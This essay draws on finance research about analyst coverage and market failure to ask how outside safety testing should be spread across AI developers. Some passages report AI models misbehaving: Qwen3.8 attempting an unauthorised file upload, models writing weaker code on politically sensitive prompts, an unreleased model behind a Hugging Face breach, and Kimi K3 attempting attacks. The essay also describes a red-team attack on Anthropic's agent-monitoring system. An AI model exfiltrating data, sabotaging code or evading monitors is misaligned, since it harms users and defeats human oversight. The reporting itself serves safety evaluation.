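For a company a hundred times smaller, both figures would be a hundred times smaller, so it could do well even if only a tenth of investors had heard of it. But small companies usually have a far smaller audience. Merton's example is a $200 million company in a $2 trillion market, with 22,500 shareholders out of about 45 million investors, so q is 0.0005. The extra return is then about 3.2 percentage points a year, which is a serious cost for a company that needs to raise money.

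Merton also used shareholder numbers for 1,387 companies at the end of 1985 to estimate how well known they were. By this measure, the smallest tenth of companies were known to about 2% as many investors as the largest tenth. The estimate is crude, partly because a pension fund counts as one shareholder even if it invests for thousands of people.

The model uses the number of investors, not analysts, so it applies to coverage only if analysts bring companies to investors' attention. Merton thinks investors have to spend time getting to know a company before they can use its announcements. Until they do, hardly anyone will react even if the company publishes excellent accounts. A small AI developer that publishes a careful system card might have the same problem.

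### Why broker closures make a good experiment

The effect of losing coverage is hard to measure by comparing companies that have many analysts with companies that have few, because analysts choose which companies to cover. They often drop a company quietly when they expect bad news, since a "sell" recommendation could offend its managers. If the company then does badly, the loss of coverage may have had nothing to do with it.

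A simple comparison between companies can show the opposite of the true effect. Billett, Garfinkel and Yu (2017), in *The effect of asymmetric information on product market outcomes*, found that companies that were harder for investors to follow had larger market shares on average. One possible reason is that companies in a strong position are freer to be secretive. When they isolated the effect of losing an analyst, they found that it reduced market share.

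Kelly and Ljungqvist could isolate the effect of losing coverage because many brokers closed their research departments after 2000. Regulators and large investors had begun to object to brokers paying for research out of trading commissions. Competition also cut brokers' trading profits, and new rules in 2003 made it harder to fund research from investment banking. Kelly and Ljungqvist identified 43 closures between 2000 and early 2008, at brokers ranging from Wells Fargo to small specialists, which ended coverage in 4,429 cases and affected 2,180 companies. According to *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency* (Chen, Kelly and Wu, 2018), 22 of the 43 closures followed mergers between brokers. Such mergers often leave two analysts covering the same company, and one of them loses their job.

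A broker is very unlikely to close its whole research department because one company it covers is about to have a bad year. Kelly and Ljungqvist found that the lost coverage did not predict how the affected companies would perform, so the closures are a natural experiment.

Researchers compare the change at companies that lost an analyst with the change at similar companies that didn't. If investment fell by 5% in the first group and 2% in the second, they would attribute the three-percentage-point difference to losing the analyst, because a recession or a change in interest rates would have affected both groups.

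### Share prices and investment

*Shaping Liquidity* (Balakrishnan, Billings and colleagues, 2013) reports that Kelly and Ljungqvist's published 2012 study found that share prices fell by between 1.12% and 2.61%. A company worth $1 billion would lose between $11 million and $26 million. The study's 2009 draft put the fall on the day of the announcement at only 0.45% to 1.12%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the draft, prices showed no sign of recovering a month later.

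Kelly and Ljungqvist argue that when an analyst stops covering a company, some investors do their own research, while others go without. Those who go without can't tell whether a share price is falling because someone has learned bad news or because someone needs cash. They face more risk, so they will pay less for the shares. The trading data fit this explanation. Institutional investors, who can more easily do their own research, increased their holdings of the affected companies by about 1.4%, while small investors sold. Kelly and Ljungqvist found the same pattern where companies lost coverage because of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

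Companies also seem to invest less after losing an analyst. Derrien and Kecskés (2013), in *The Real Effects of Financial Shocks*, found that these companies cut investment by 1.9% of total assets and the money they raised by 2.0%, compared with similar companies. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is $19 million less investment. Derrien and Kecskés think that investors who know less about a company charge it more for capital, so it raises and invests less. This seems plausible, but the investment cut is surprisingly large given how little share prices fell, so there may be other reasons.

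Billett and colleagues found that affected companies also had market share outcomes 4% to 5% worse than those of similar companies. Investors who can't easily check a company's profits may withdraw funding too quickly after poor results. Competitors can exploit this, for example by cutting prices to make those results worse.

### Bad news travels slowly

Coverage also affects how quickly investors learn about a company. In *Bad News Travels Slowly*, Hong, Lim and Stein (2000) studied momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising and of those that have fallen to keep falling. If all investors learned news at once, prices would adjust immediately and show little momentum. Strong momentum therefore suggests that news is spreading slowly.

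*Bad News Travels Slowly*, a 1998 NBER working paper by Hong and colleagues, calculates the profit from buying the 30% of shares with the best recent performance and betting against the 30% with the worst. According to a summary of the paper, this strategy earned 0.53% a month across all companies from 1980 to 1996. It earned 1.43% a month among companies worth about $45 million on average, and almost nothing among the largest. It lost money among the very smallest companies, probably because so few people traded their shares. Among companies of similar size, it earned 1.13% a month where few analysts followed the company and 0.72% where many did.

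Low coverage slowed bad news much more than good news. Hong and colleagues suggest that managers will publicise good news themselves to raise the share price, but have less reason to publicise bad news. Investors therefore depend on analysts mainly for bad news. AI developers have similar incentives, so they are likely to advertise a record benchmark score but not a weak safeguard.

This study didn't use broker closures, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect. Companies with few analysts for their size may be unusual in other ways that slow the spread of news.

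### How managers behave with fewer people watching

Lower investment mostly hurts the company and its shareholders. Several studies suggest that managers also behave worse when they have fewer observers, which matters more for AI safety.

Much of this research concerns earnings management, which means using the flexibility in accounting rules, or sometimes the timing of real spending, to make profits look better or smoother than they are. Yu (2008), in *Analyst coverage and earnings management*, found that companies with more analysts did less of it. Analysts might prefer to cover honest companies, so Yu also looked at differences in coverage that came from brokers growing or shrinking, or from a company joining the S&P 500 index, and got similar results.

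Chen, Harford and Lin (2015), in *Do analysts matter for governance?*, studied companies that lost coverage because brokers closed or merged. Afterwards, the companies' chief executives received more excess pay, and their managers were more likely to manipulate earnings and to make acquisitions that destroyed value. Shareholders also valued these companies' cash less, presumably because they expected managers to waste some of it. Most of these effects came mainly from companies that had few analysts to begin with.

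Shareholders bear most of the cost in these examples. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Jing, Keasey and colleagues, 2024) looked at toxic pollution, which mostly harms other people. American plants above a certain size have to report their releases of hazardous chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The study used these reports to compare 254 companies that lost coverage between 1999 and 2011 with 116 similar companies that didn't.

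Emissions at the affected companies rose by 0.361 on a logarithmic scale, relative to the comparison group. Jing and colleagues describe this as 36.1%, although the exact conversion is about 43%. The median company in their sample released about 64,000 pounds of toxic chemicals a year, so the increase would be between 23,000 and 28,000 pounds. Emissions also rose relative to sales, so the companies weren't just producing more. EPA enforcement actions against them rose by 7.3%.

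The increase came mainly from companies that had polluted relatively little before, so the total amount of extra pollution may have been modest. It is still a striking result, because analysts' main job is to forecast profits. Jing and colleagues found several ways in which losing one could affect pollution:

- Analysts asked fewer questions about the environment on the companies' conference calls.
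- Public pension funds and other long-term investors held fewer of the companies' shares.
- The companies spent less on environmental protection and filed fewer green patents.
- They became less likely to link executives' pay to environmental goals or to have a sustainability committee.

The effect was stronger at companies with weak internal governance and at companies with plants far from the EPA's regional offices. This suggests that outside observers matter most where other oversight is weak. Jing and colleagues also cite research in which monitoring by analysts improved workplace safety.

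But analysts may need support from other institutions to have this effect. *Analyst coverage, earnings management and financial development* (2013) used data from 21 countries. When a company gained analysts, it managed its earnings less in countries with highly developed financial systems, but not in the others. This may be because managers have less to fear from an analyst's criticism if investors and regulators can't do much about it.

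### The pressure to hit a forecast

Analysts can also make some company behaviour worse, because investors often punish companies that miss an earnings forecast. *The dark side of analyst coverage* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2017) describes research by Shawn Huang and colleagues, which found that companies with more analysts were more likely to beat the forecast. They were even more likely to match it exactly or beat it by a single cent per share, which is unlikely to happen so often by luck.

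*Living up to Analyst Expectations* (Shore, 2023) provides stronger evidence that forecasts affect reported earnings. When brokers merge and an optimistic analyst leaves, the average forecast for a company falls even though nothing about the company has changed. Shore found that reported earnings moved one-for-one with such shifts, so if the average forecast fell by two cents a share, the company would report about two cents less. The change came from accruals, which are entries for income and costs that don't yet involve cash, so managers seem to have adjusted the accounts to match the forecast. Shore also found that investors regarded these adjustments as costly to the company.

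These findings seem to contradict those of Yu and of Chen, Harford and Lin, but both sets of findings could be right. Managers of companies covered by many analysts may manipulate their accounts less overall, but focus the remaining manipulation on the number that gets the most attention.

The same pressure might discourage long-term projects. New products can take years to become profitable, and a manager who has to meet a forecast every quarter may prefer to spend less on them. A 2013 study by He and Tian, summarised by Billett and colleagues, looked at companies that lost coverage when brokers closed or merged, and found that they became more innovative. This is hard to reconcile with Derrien and Kecskés's finding that companies cut spending on research and development after losing an analyst. Perhaps the companies took more risks with a smaller budget, but the two studies together leave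 it unclear whether less coverage is good or bad for innovation.

Jing and colleagues found that companies polluted more after losing an analyst. Pressure to meet forecasts could in theory increase pollution too, if managers cut spending on pollution control to raise short-term profits, and losing an analyst would ease that pressure. So for pollution, the benefits of having someone watching seem to outweigh the harm from pressure.

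### Who fills the gap?

Companies can replace some of the lost information themselves. Balakrishnan and colleagues used the same broker closures to study guidance, a company's own forecast of its earnings. When a company lost an analyst, its shares became less liquid, meaning they were harder to trade without moving the price. Companies that already gave guidance responded by giving more, and within a quarter their liquidity had returned on average to nearly its earlier level. The extra disclosure also raised their market value.

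Companies that had never given guidance almost never started, and their liquidity did not recover. Only 57 companies gave guidance for the first time in the quarter after losing an analyst. Balakrishnan and colleagues infer that the rest thought the drawbacks of committing to regular disclosure outweighed the benefits. For example, shareholders might sue over a wrong forecast. Companies also responded only if the analyst they lost had served small investors, who have fewer other sources of information.

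Not every study finds this increase in disclosure. Billett and colleagues compared companies that lost coverage with similar ones that didn't, and found no significant difference in how their use of earnings forecasts changed. The results may differ partly because Balakrishnan and colleagues measured the increase only among companies that already gave guidance. Even if Balakrishnan and colleagues are right, voluntary disclosure would mostly help companies that were already fairly open.

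Investors can also do more research of their own. Chen, Kelly and Wu studied companies that had five or fewer analysts before a broker closed. After the closure, share prices reflected earnings news more slowly. Hedge funds, private investment funds with the money and skill to do their own research, then became more active. Their staff were more likely to ask questions on the companies' conference calls, and searches of the companies' official filings rose, especially from internet addresses likely to belong to hedge funds. Where hedge funds were very active, share prices were eventually about as accurate as before.

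However, mutual funds, banks and insurance companies hardly changed their behaviour. The hedge funds also earned higher returns on the affected shares, which gave them a good reason to do the work and keep the results private. Other people could learn something from the share price, but a customer or a neighbour of one of the company's plants would learn much less from it than from a published report.

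### Losing one analyst or losing all of them

The experiments with broker closures mostly measure the effect of losing a single analyst. The companies in Kelly and Ljungqvist's study were larger than average and had more analysts, so most still had plenty of coverage afterwards. The table shows how much coverage companies had before and how much they lost in the main studies of such losses.

| Study | What it measured | Coverage lost | Coverage before the loss |
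|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and Ljungqvist | Share prices | Usually one analyst | Above average |
| Derrien and Kecskés | Investment and financing | One analyst | Not limited to companies with few analysts |
| Billett and colleagues | Market share | At least one analyst | Varied; larger effect at companies with few analysts |
| Chen, Harford and Lin | Managers' conduct | Some coverage | Varied; most effects mainly at companies with few analysts |
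| Jing and colleagues | Toxic emissions | About one analyst | From 4.5 analysts on average in the lowest third of companies to 17.4 in the highest |
| Chen, Kelly and Wu | Accuracy of share prices | Usually one analyst | Five analysts or fewer |

Losing one analyst out of 15 should matter less than losing one out of two, and the results on pollution support this. Jing and colleagues found that pollution rose by 0.527 on the logarithmic scale among the third of affected companies with the fewest analysts, and by 0.285 among the third with the most, an increase small enough that it could have been chance. But even companies in the first group had 4.5 analysts on average. The loss of a company's last analyst could do much more damage than any of these studies found, although they can't show how much more.

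Khorana, Mola and Rau (2009), in *Is there life after loss of analyst coverage?*, studied companies that lost every analyst and never got one back. About 10% of covered American companies lost all their coverage each year between 1983 and 2004. To exclude companies that were already about to leave the stock market, Khorana and colleagues kept only the 2,753 that stayed listed for at least another year. Most were very small, with a median market value of $34 million. The researchers matched these companies with others that still had analysts and had a similar risk of bankruptcy and potential to earn money for brokers.

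Between one and two years after losing all analyst coverage, 29% of the companies left the stock market, compared with 8% of the matched companies. Between two and five years after, the figures were 34% and 18%. The companies without analysts also sold less, earned lower profits and issued less new equity. In a statistical model that adjusted for the risk of bankruptcy and the potential revenue for brokers, losing all coverage made a company 26% more likely to leave the market, a much smaller difference than in the raw figures.

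Losing all coverage probably did not cause all of this damage. In these cases, unlike the broker closures, analysts chose to stop covering a company, and they may have known about problems that didn't yet show up in its accounts. Khorana and colleagues think this explains part of their result.

To separate the two explanations, the study looked at companies that had been performing well, which analysts had probably dropped because covering them brought in too little business. These companies' profits held up after they lost coverage, but their market value and liquidity fell relative to the matched companies, and institutions held fewer of their shares. The fall in value therefore probably came from the lost attention, as Merton's model would predict.

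The closure experiments couldn't include companies that had never had an analyst, because those companies had no coverage to lose. The closest evidence comes from companies that regained coverage after a period without any. Khorana and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Demiroglu and Ryngaert, which found that the share prices of such companies rose significantly when analysts returned. Analysts may have returned because the companies' prospects were improving, so we can't attribute the whole rise to coverage. But if coverage caused even part of it, some of the harm from lacking coverage can be undone.

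## What are the costs when an AI developer goes unexamined?

Leaving an AI developer unexamined can hurt its customers, the people who build on its models, its investors, regulators, and people who never chose to use its products. The last group may well suffer most. This limits what we can learn from the finance research, because most of it measures losses to shareholders.

### What American companies knew about the Chinese models they adopted

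On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), three companies gave them documents and briefings:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the US. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
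- DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could drop most of them almost immediately, but one was part of a larger system and could take six months to replace.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out.

Until then, Cursor's customers couldn't have looked up safety tests of the underlying model because they didn't know which model it was. The government also knew little. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer, so sales figures wouldn't have shown how much they used these models. The committees' seven-month investigation covered only three companies in any detail.

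The committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are both Republicans, and they want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China announced the findings in its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), under a headline accusing China of trying to get American companies "addicted". Chinese industry experts had already called the inquiry politically driven in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

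The facts about the three companies are probably reliable, since they come largely from the companies themselves. The chairmen's conclusions need more caution. The chairmen looked only at Chinese models, so they can't show that companies know less about Qwen than about a model from Mistral or Meta. They also reviewed internal evaluation records, so there was at least some testing. But a company can check that a model answers customers correctly and still know very little about how it behaves under attack.

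### What each group loses

A cautious business loses something even if the model turns out to be safe. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, express the value of an AI investment to a buyer as:

risk-adjusted value = E − λ × σ

Here E is the average return the buyer expects, σ is how much the return could vary (its standard deviation), and λ is how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a company expects a model to save it $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $400,000, and λ is 0.5. The model is then worth $800,000 to the company. If a trustworthy test halved the uncertainty, the model would be worth $900,000, so the company should be willing to pay up to $100,000 for the test. Tomei and colleagues point out that some AI providers have promised to cover customers' losses without limit to keep selling. Google can make such a promise far more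 credibly than a startup.

People who build on a model can inherit flaws they wouldn't think to look for. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) found that Qwen won't discuss certain subjects, including the Tiananmen Square massacre. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a more worrying flaw. House committees cited independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A software company that tested such a model with ordinary prompts would miss this.

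Sometimes the only warning about a developer's model comes from a competitor. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cohere saw the attempted upload in a test. The result was rare, and Cohere sells models that compete with Qwen, but a company like Airbnb would still want to know whether anyone else can reproduce it.

Companies tell investors mostly good news about AI. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 7,800 filings in which listed American companies announced significant events involving AI. About two thirds were overwhelmingly positive. Private companies don't have to make these filings.

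Outsiders, such as the customers of a hacked bank, may lose the most, and they can't protect themselves by choosing another product. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the hackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

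But CAISI and UK AISI had both tested DeepSeek models and published their concerns, so this isn't an example of harm from an unexamined model. More testing might have given the banks a better warning, but it wouldn't have removed the model from the attacker's computer. Few testers examine the modified image models that people use to make sexual images of children, so those models are better examples. Even there, we can't tell how much harm earlier testing would have prevented. It is hard to find clear evidence that a lack of testing caused a particular harm, partly because investigators often can't identify the model involved.

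### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. If buyers can't tell bad cars ("lemons") from good ones, they will pay the same for both. Owners of good cars then can't get what their cars are worth, so some don't sell. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners of good cars drop out.

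In Akerlof's most extreme example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer. At a price of 1, owners will sell only cars with a quality of 1 or less. The average quality of these is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

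A similar problem could affect AI developers that spend money on safety. The figures below are invented and cover one customer's use of a model for a year. The careful developer spends an extra $25,000 on safety, which saves the customer $40,000 in failures such as leaked data.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of providing the service | $80,000 | $55,000 |
| Value to the customer | $100,000 | $60,000 |

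Suppose 40% of developers are careful and customers can't tell which. The average service is worth:

0.4 × $100,000 + 0.6 × $60,000 = $76,000

Customers won't pay more than this, so a careful developer loses at least $4,000 on each one, while a careless developer can make up to $21,000. The careful developer has to cut its safety work or leave the market. Once only careless developers remain, customers will pay at most $60,000. The total gain from each sale, shared between the customer and the developer, falls from $20,000 to $5,000. (If at least half of the developers were careful, the average value would be $80,000 or more, and they could survive.)

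Customers would pay a careful developer $90,000 if they could recognise one, so reliable information would solve the problem in this example. Information might not be enough if outsiders suffer most of the damage. Suppose they bear $35,000 of the $40,000, so the careless service is worth $95,000 to the customer. If the careless developer charges $70,000, the customer gains $25,000. The careful developer can't charge less than $80,000 without losing money, so the customer would gain at most $20,000 by choosing it. A fully informed, self-interested customer will therefore choose the careless developer. That sale produces a total gain of $5,000 after subtracting the harm to outsiders, compared with $20,000 from the careful developer.

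The AI market hasn't collapsed like the one in Akerlof's example. Customers can quickly find out whether a model writes good code, so developers still have a strong incentive to make capable models. Safety is much harder for customers to judge, so developers are more likely to cut back on it.

Free open-weight models make it even harder to recover the cost of safety work. If Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for Qwen, Alibaba can't charge Airbnb more for a safer version, however much Airbnb knows about the model's safety. Alibaba might still benefit through its reputation or sales of other services.

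Akerlof pointed out that brand names can help, because a disappointed customer can avoid the brand. But brands mostly help companies that people already know. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants which ones they trusted most. Among people who knew of an assistant but had never used it, the share who put it in their top three was 60% for Gemini, 54% for ChatGPT and 41% for Claude. Among Claude's users the share was 76%, though many of them may have chosen Claude because they already trusted it. A careful developer that few people have heard of would probably find it even harder to win trust.

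### Why silence should give careless developers away

In theory, developers could solve the lemons problem by publishing their test results. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes an argument that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made in 1981. Suppose three developers would score 90, 60 and 30 on a reliable safety test. If none publishes, customers will assume each scores 60, the average. The best developer therefore publishes its 90. Customers now know the other two average 45, so the second developer publishes its 60. The last developer can stay silent, but customers will know it scored 30.

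The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had published safety results that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model, and nine of those had them by launch. The count probably includes many minor releases, and the companies may have tested more models privately. Even so, this is far from every developer except the worst publishing its results.

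The theory needs several strong assumptions, and most of them seem not to hold for AI. One is that publishing costs nothing. If it is costly, only developers with good enough results will publish, so a developer's silence no longer means that its model is the worst. Dranove and Jin see a similar pattern among American hospitals, where those with high rankings advertise them and average ones tend not to.

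The theory also assumes that sellers already know the quality of their products. An AI developer may have to pay for expensive tests to find out, and bad results could embarrass it. Requiring developers to publish everything they find could discourage testing further. A drug company that must publish every study of side effects might run fewer of them, and an AI developer could likewise avoid looking for dangerous abilities. A rule that requires testing as well as publication would avoid this problem.

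Voluntary disclosure also depends on buyers treating silence as a bad sign. Brendel reviewed studies of voluntary disclosure and found that buyers systematically fail to do this, especially in more complex markets. Sellers mostly respond rationally to this, so those with bad results can get away with hiding them.

Even developers with fairly good results may prefer not to publish them if the subject could put people off that type of product altogether. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette manufacturer wanted to discuss long-term harm, even if its own cigarettes were less harmful than others. Makers of AI companions might be reluctant to publish results on emotional dependence for the same reason.

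### Do buyers and investors respond to safety information?

Experiments suggest that people use information about quality when it is presented simply. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had participants complete tasks themselves or hand them to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality. Without any information about the systems, participants used AI too little when low-quality systems were rare and too much when such systems were common.

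Some participants could see each system's accuracy, but not a second score for the quality of its data. This helped them avoid bad systems, or "lemons", enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Another group saw both scores in a market with many lemons. They avoided the lemons but were too cautious about the good systems, handing over only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They lost about 20% compared with handing over everything. So a short, clear test result could help a lot, and a long system card might not help much more.

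People will also pay for protection. In the experiment behind *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants offered close to the theoretically ideal amount for a label guaranteeing that their data wouldn't leak. Real safety tests can't guarantee safety, so people may pay less for them. Zou asked people to choose between hypothetical subscriptions and estimated that they would pay $11.20 a month to stop humans from reviewing their conversations, though they may pay less when the money is real. Zou also found that nearly everyone worried about privacy, but that knowledge, rather than worry, determined who did something about it.

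In all of these experiments, the information was about risks to the buyers themselves, so the results don't show that customers would pay more for a model that is less useful to hackers. Businesses may also care less about safety than these participants did. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies would always ignore safety problems to save money upfront. This is his opinion, and it seems too strong, since many businesses pay for closed models when free ones are available, though they may be paying for better performance.

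There is less evidence about investors. Strauss and colleagues cite a count of American lawsuits in which shareholders accused companies of misleading them about AI. There were seven in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in 2025 by October, when they wrote. These investors cared whether companies told the truth about AI, but they may not have cared about safety tests.

### How far does the comparison with listed companies go?

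Most AI developers aren't publicly traded, so they have no share price that could fall when testers ignore them. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, complain that OpenAI and Anthropic can raise vast sums without public filings, although Anthropic has since filed to go public. A few large investors who fund a startup can ask to see its safety tests before they invest, so they don't depend on published research the way small shareholders depend on analysts. Alibaba and Google are publicly traded, but their investors care about much more than the safety of Qwen or Gemini.

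Obscure AI developers publish so little that the first serious test of one could reveal much more than an extra analyst would about a company with audited accounts. Its results would also be harder to interpret. Analysts can compare companies by their earnings, but safety has no agreed equivalent. A model can be good at refusing requests about biological weapons and bad at protecting children, so customers can't easily tell which developer is safest. Developers also have no quarterly safety forecast to hit, however, so they face less pressure to manipulate one particular number.

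Hedge funds could profit from studying companies that had lost an analyst, but nobody can bet against the shares of a private AI lab, so finding its flaws is less profitable. Security companies and competitors have some reason to look for flaws, but they will probably choose well-known models too.

The table gives a rough judgement of which findings from finance apply to AI developers.

| When a listed company loses an analyst or has few | Does it apply to AI developers? |
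|---|---|
| Its share price falls slightly | Not to private developers, and probably hardly at all to large listed ones |
| It raises and invests less money | Perhaps for obscure developers; unlikely for well-funded startups |
| Bad news about it spreads slowly | Yes, and probably more so, because less disclosure is compulsory |
| Its managers behave worse | Probably, but the size of the effect is unknown |
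| It discloses more, if it was already fairly open | Probably, which does little about the most secretive developers |
| Hedge funds do their own research | Mostly not |

The study of toxic pollution is the closest match, because most of the harm fell on people outside the companies. But those companies still had to report their emissions, and the EPA could punish them for breaking the law. Many AI developers face no comparable reporting rules or penalties. Outside testers might therefore matter more for these developers, since no one else is watching them. But the testers might achieve less, because a developer can ignore a bad result if neither its customers nor a regulator will act on it.

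## Why does scrutiny gather on a few developers, and how much of that is justified?

Testers have a good reason to spend more time on the strongest models, because new dangerous abilities usually appear there first. But they also choose models because the developer invites them, someone will pay for the work, or readers are interested, and these reasons have little to do with risk. The higher risk justifies giving Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a lot of attention, but not testing their models for the same dangers over and over while some widely used models get no serious tests.

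### The case for concentrating on the strongest models

UK AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, and the most capable models have consistently been closed. Some of the largest jumps it has seen came in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A tester who studied only weaker models that month would have missed both. Brundage and colleagues point out that people who think risk closely follows capability may want particular scrutiny of the most capable systems and the companies building them.

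Good testers are also scarce. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR carried out the first assessment from inside a leading developer in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. The attacks revealed several unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. If one incident stretches evaluators this far, they probably can't also examine dozens of small developers.

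The leading companies also have unreleased models, including the one mainly responsible for the breach, that are stronger than their public ones. Outsiders can examine these models only with the companies' help. If the few people who get that help spend their time elsewhere, nobody else can examine the models.

Some people think the main danger lies in how these companies use their own models. In the LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the biggest problem is AI that keeps improving itself until nobody can contain it. According to danielms, current open-weight models aren't intelligent enough and can't work for long enough to start this process, and smaller labs lack the computing power. danielms adds that the leading companies' internal models are far ahead at AI research, and that the gap is probably widening. danielms calls for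 a halt to frontier development, but says this doesn't require a ban on open weights. danielms discloses working at a company that serves open-weight models.

Tests of the strongest models can also warn everyone else. UK AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a "preparation time", during which people defending computer systems can use the best closed models before attackers can download something similar. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies the same idea to an AI takeover. If closed models turn out to be safe and open ones dangerous, people would have about six months to prepare, with warnings and help from the closed models.

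### How long is the warning?

The length of the warning depends on how far open models trail closed ones. CAISI and UK AISI have both estimated this, and so has the research group Epoch AI. Two other estimates come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and from a post with a similar title, *How far behind are open models?*

| Source | Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
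| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, in five subjects | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, on 17 benchmarks | 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, 4 to 6 on public ones |
| Epoch AI | The best open and closed models since January 2026, on its own index | 4 months on average |
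| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, on one index | 64 days when the weights came out |

CAISI used a method from school testing, treating 35 models as students and the tasks in 16 benchmarks as exam questions, to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On the resulting scale, a lead of 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high (3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5). On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. To estimate the lag, CAISI looked for the earlier American model that performed most like V4 Pro. The closest match was GPT-5, released eight months before V4 Pro.

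The choice of benchmarks seems to explain much of the difference between this figure and the two months that DeepSeek's own results implied. DeepSeek chose which results to report, while CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance. Other open models also look closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that developers of open models train towards public tests or fail to remove the answers from their training data.

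The private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap, though. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which can make the models perform slightly worse. Some closed models may also have had an unfair advantage, because their developers' servers received questions that were supposed to be private.

UK AISI measured only hacking ability. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched a model nearly seven months older, but this is weaker evidence because there were fewer attacks. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to maximize their performance.

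The estimates also disagree about the trend. UK AISI found that the hacking gap had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025, while *How far behind are open models?* found that the general gap had grown since January 2025. Both could be right, since they measured different abilities. SemiAnalysis adjusts for benchmark difficulty by setting each era's best result to 100 and scoring the other models relative to it. By this measure, open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, but one matched the newer GPT-4o by that December.

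The newest figures most weaken the case for testing only the three leading developers. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier on a testing firm's index, according to Raschka. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it had already beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another of the firm's indexes. If capability alone decided who gets tested, Moonshot would get nearly as much attention as OpenAI.

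Two months is also very little time for a hospital to fix its software. Raschka notes that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Testing those models before release would therefore give more warning, which is a good argument for the kind of access METR had at Anthropic.

### What a test of one company can't show about another

A test of GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability gives some idea of what a DeepSeek model might be able to do in several months, but no information about whether DeepSeek will train its model to refuse attackers, protect unreleased weights from thieves or tell anyone about an accident. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post about open models, says that many companies making them have typically included few significant safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting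 attacks, and a test of Claude could not have shown this in advance.

Test results may not even carry over from one model to another at the same company. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer usually has many versions of a model, including internal research models and copies adapted for particular customers. An auditor could correctly find that the main product is safe and miss a more dangerous version elsewhere. They add that auditors can easily end up examining what is easiest to see rather than what is riskiest. A good result for one OpenAI model is therefore very weak evidence about Mistral's models.

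The early-warning argument also depends on someone testing the followers. UK AISI had to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to learn that the hacking gap had narrowed. Without such tests, defenders warned of a dangerous ability would not know when the followers' models had gained it.

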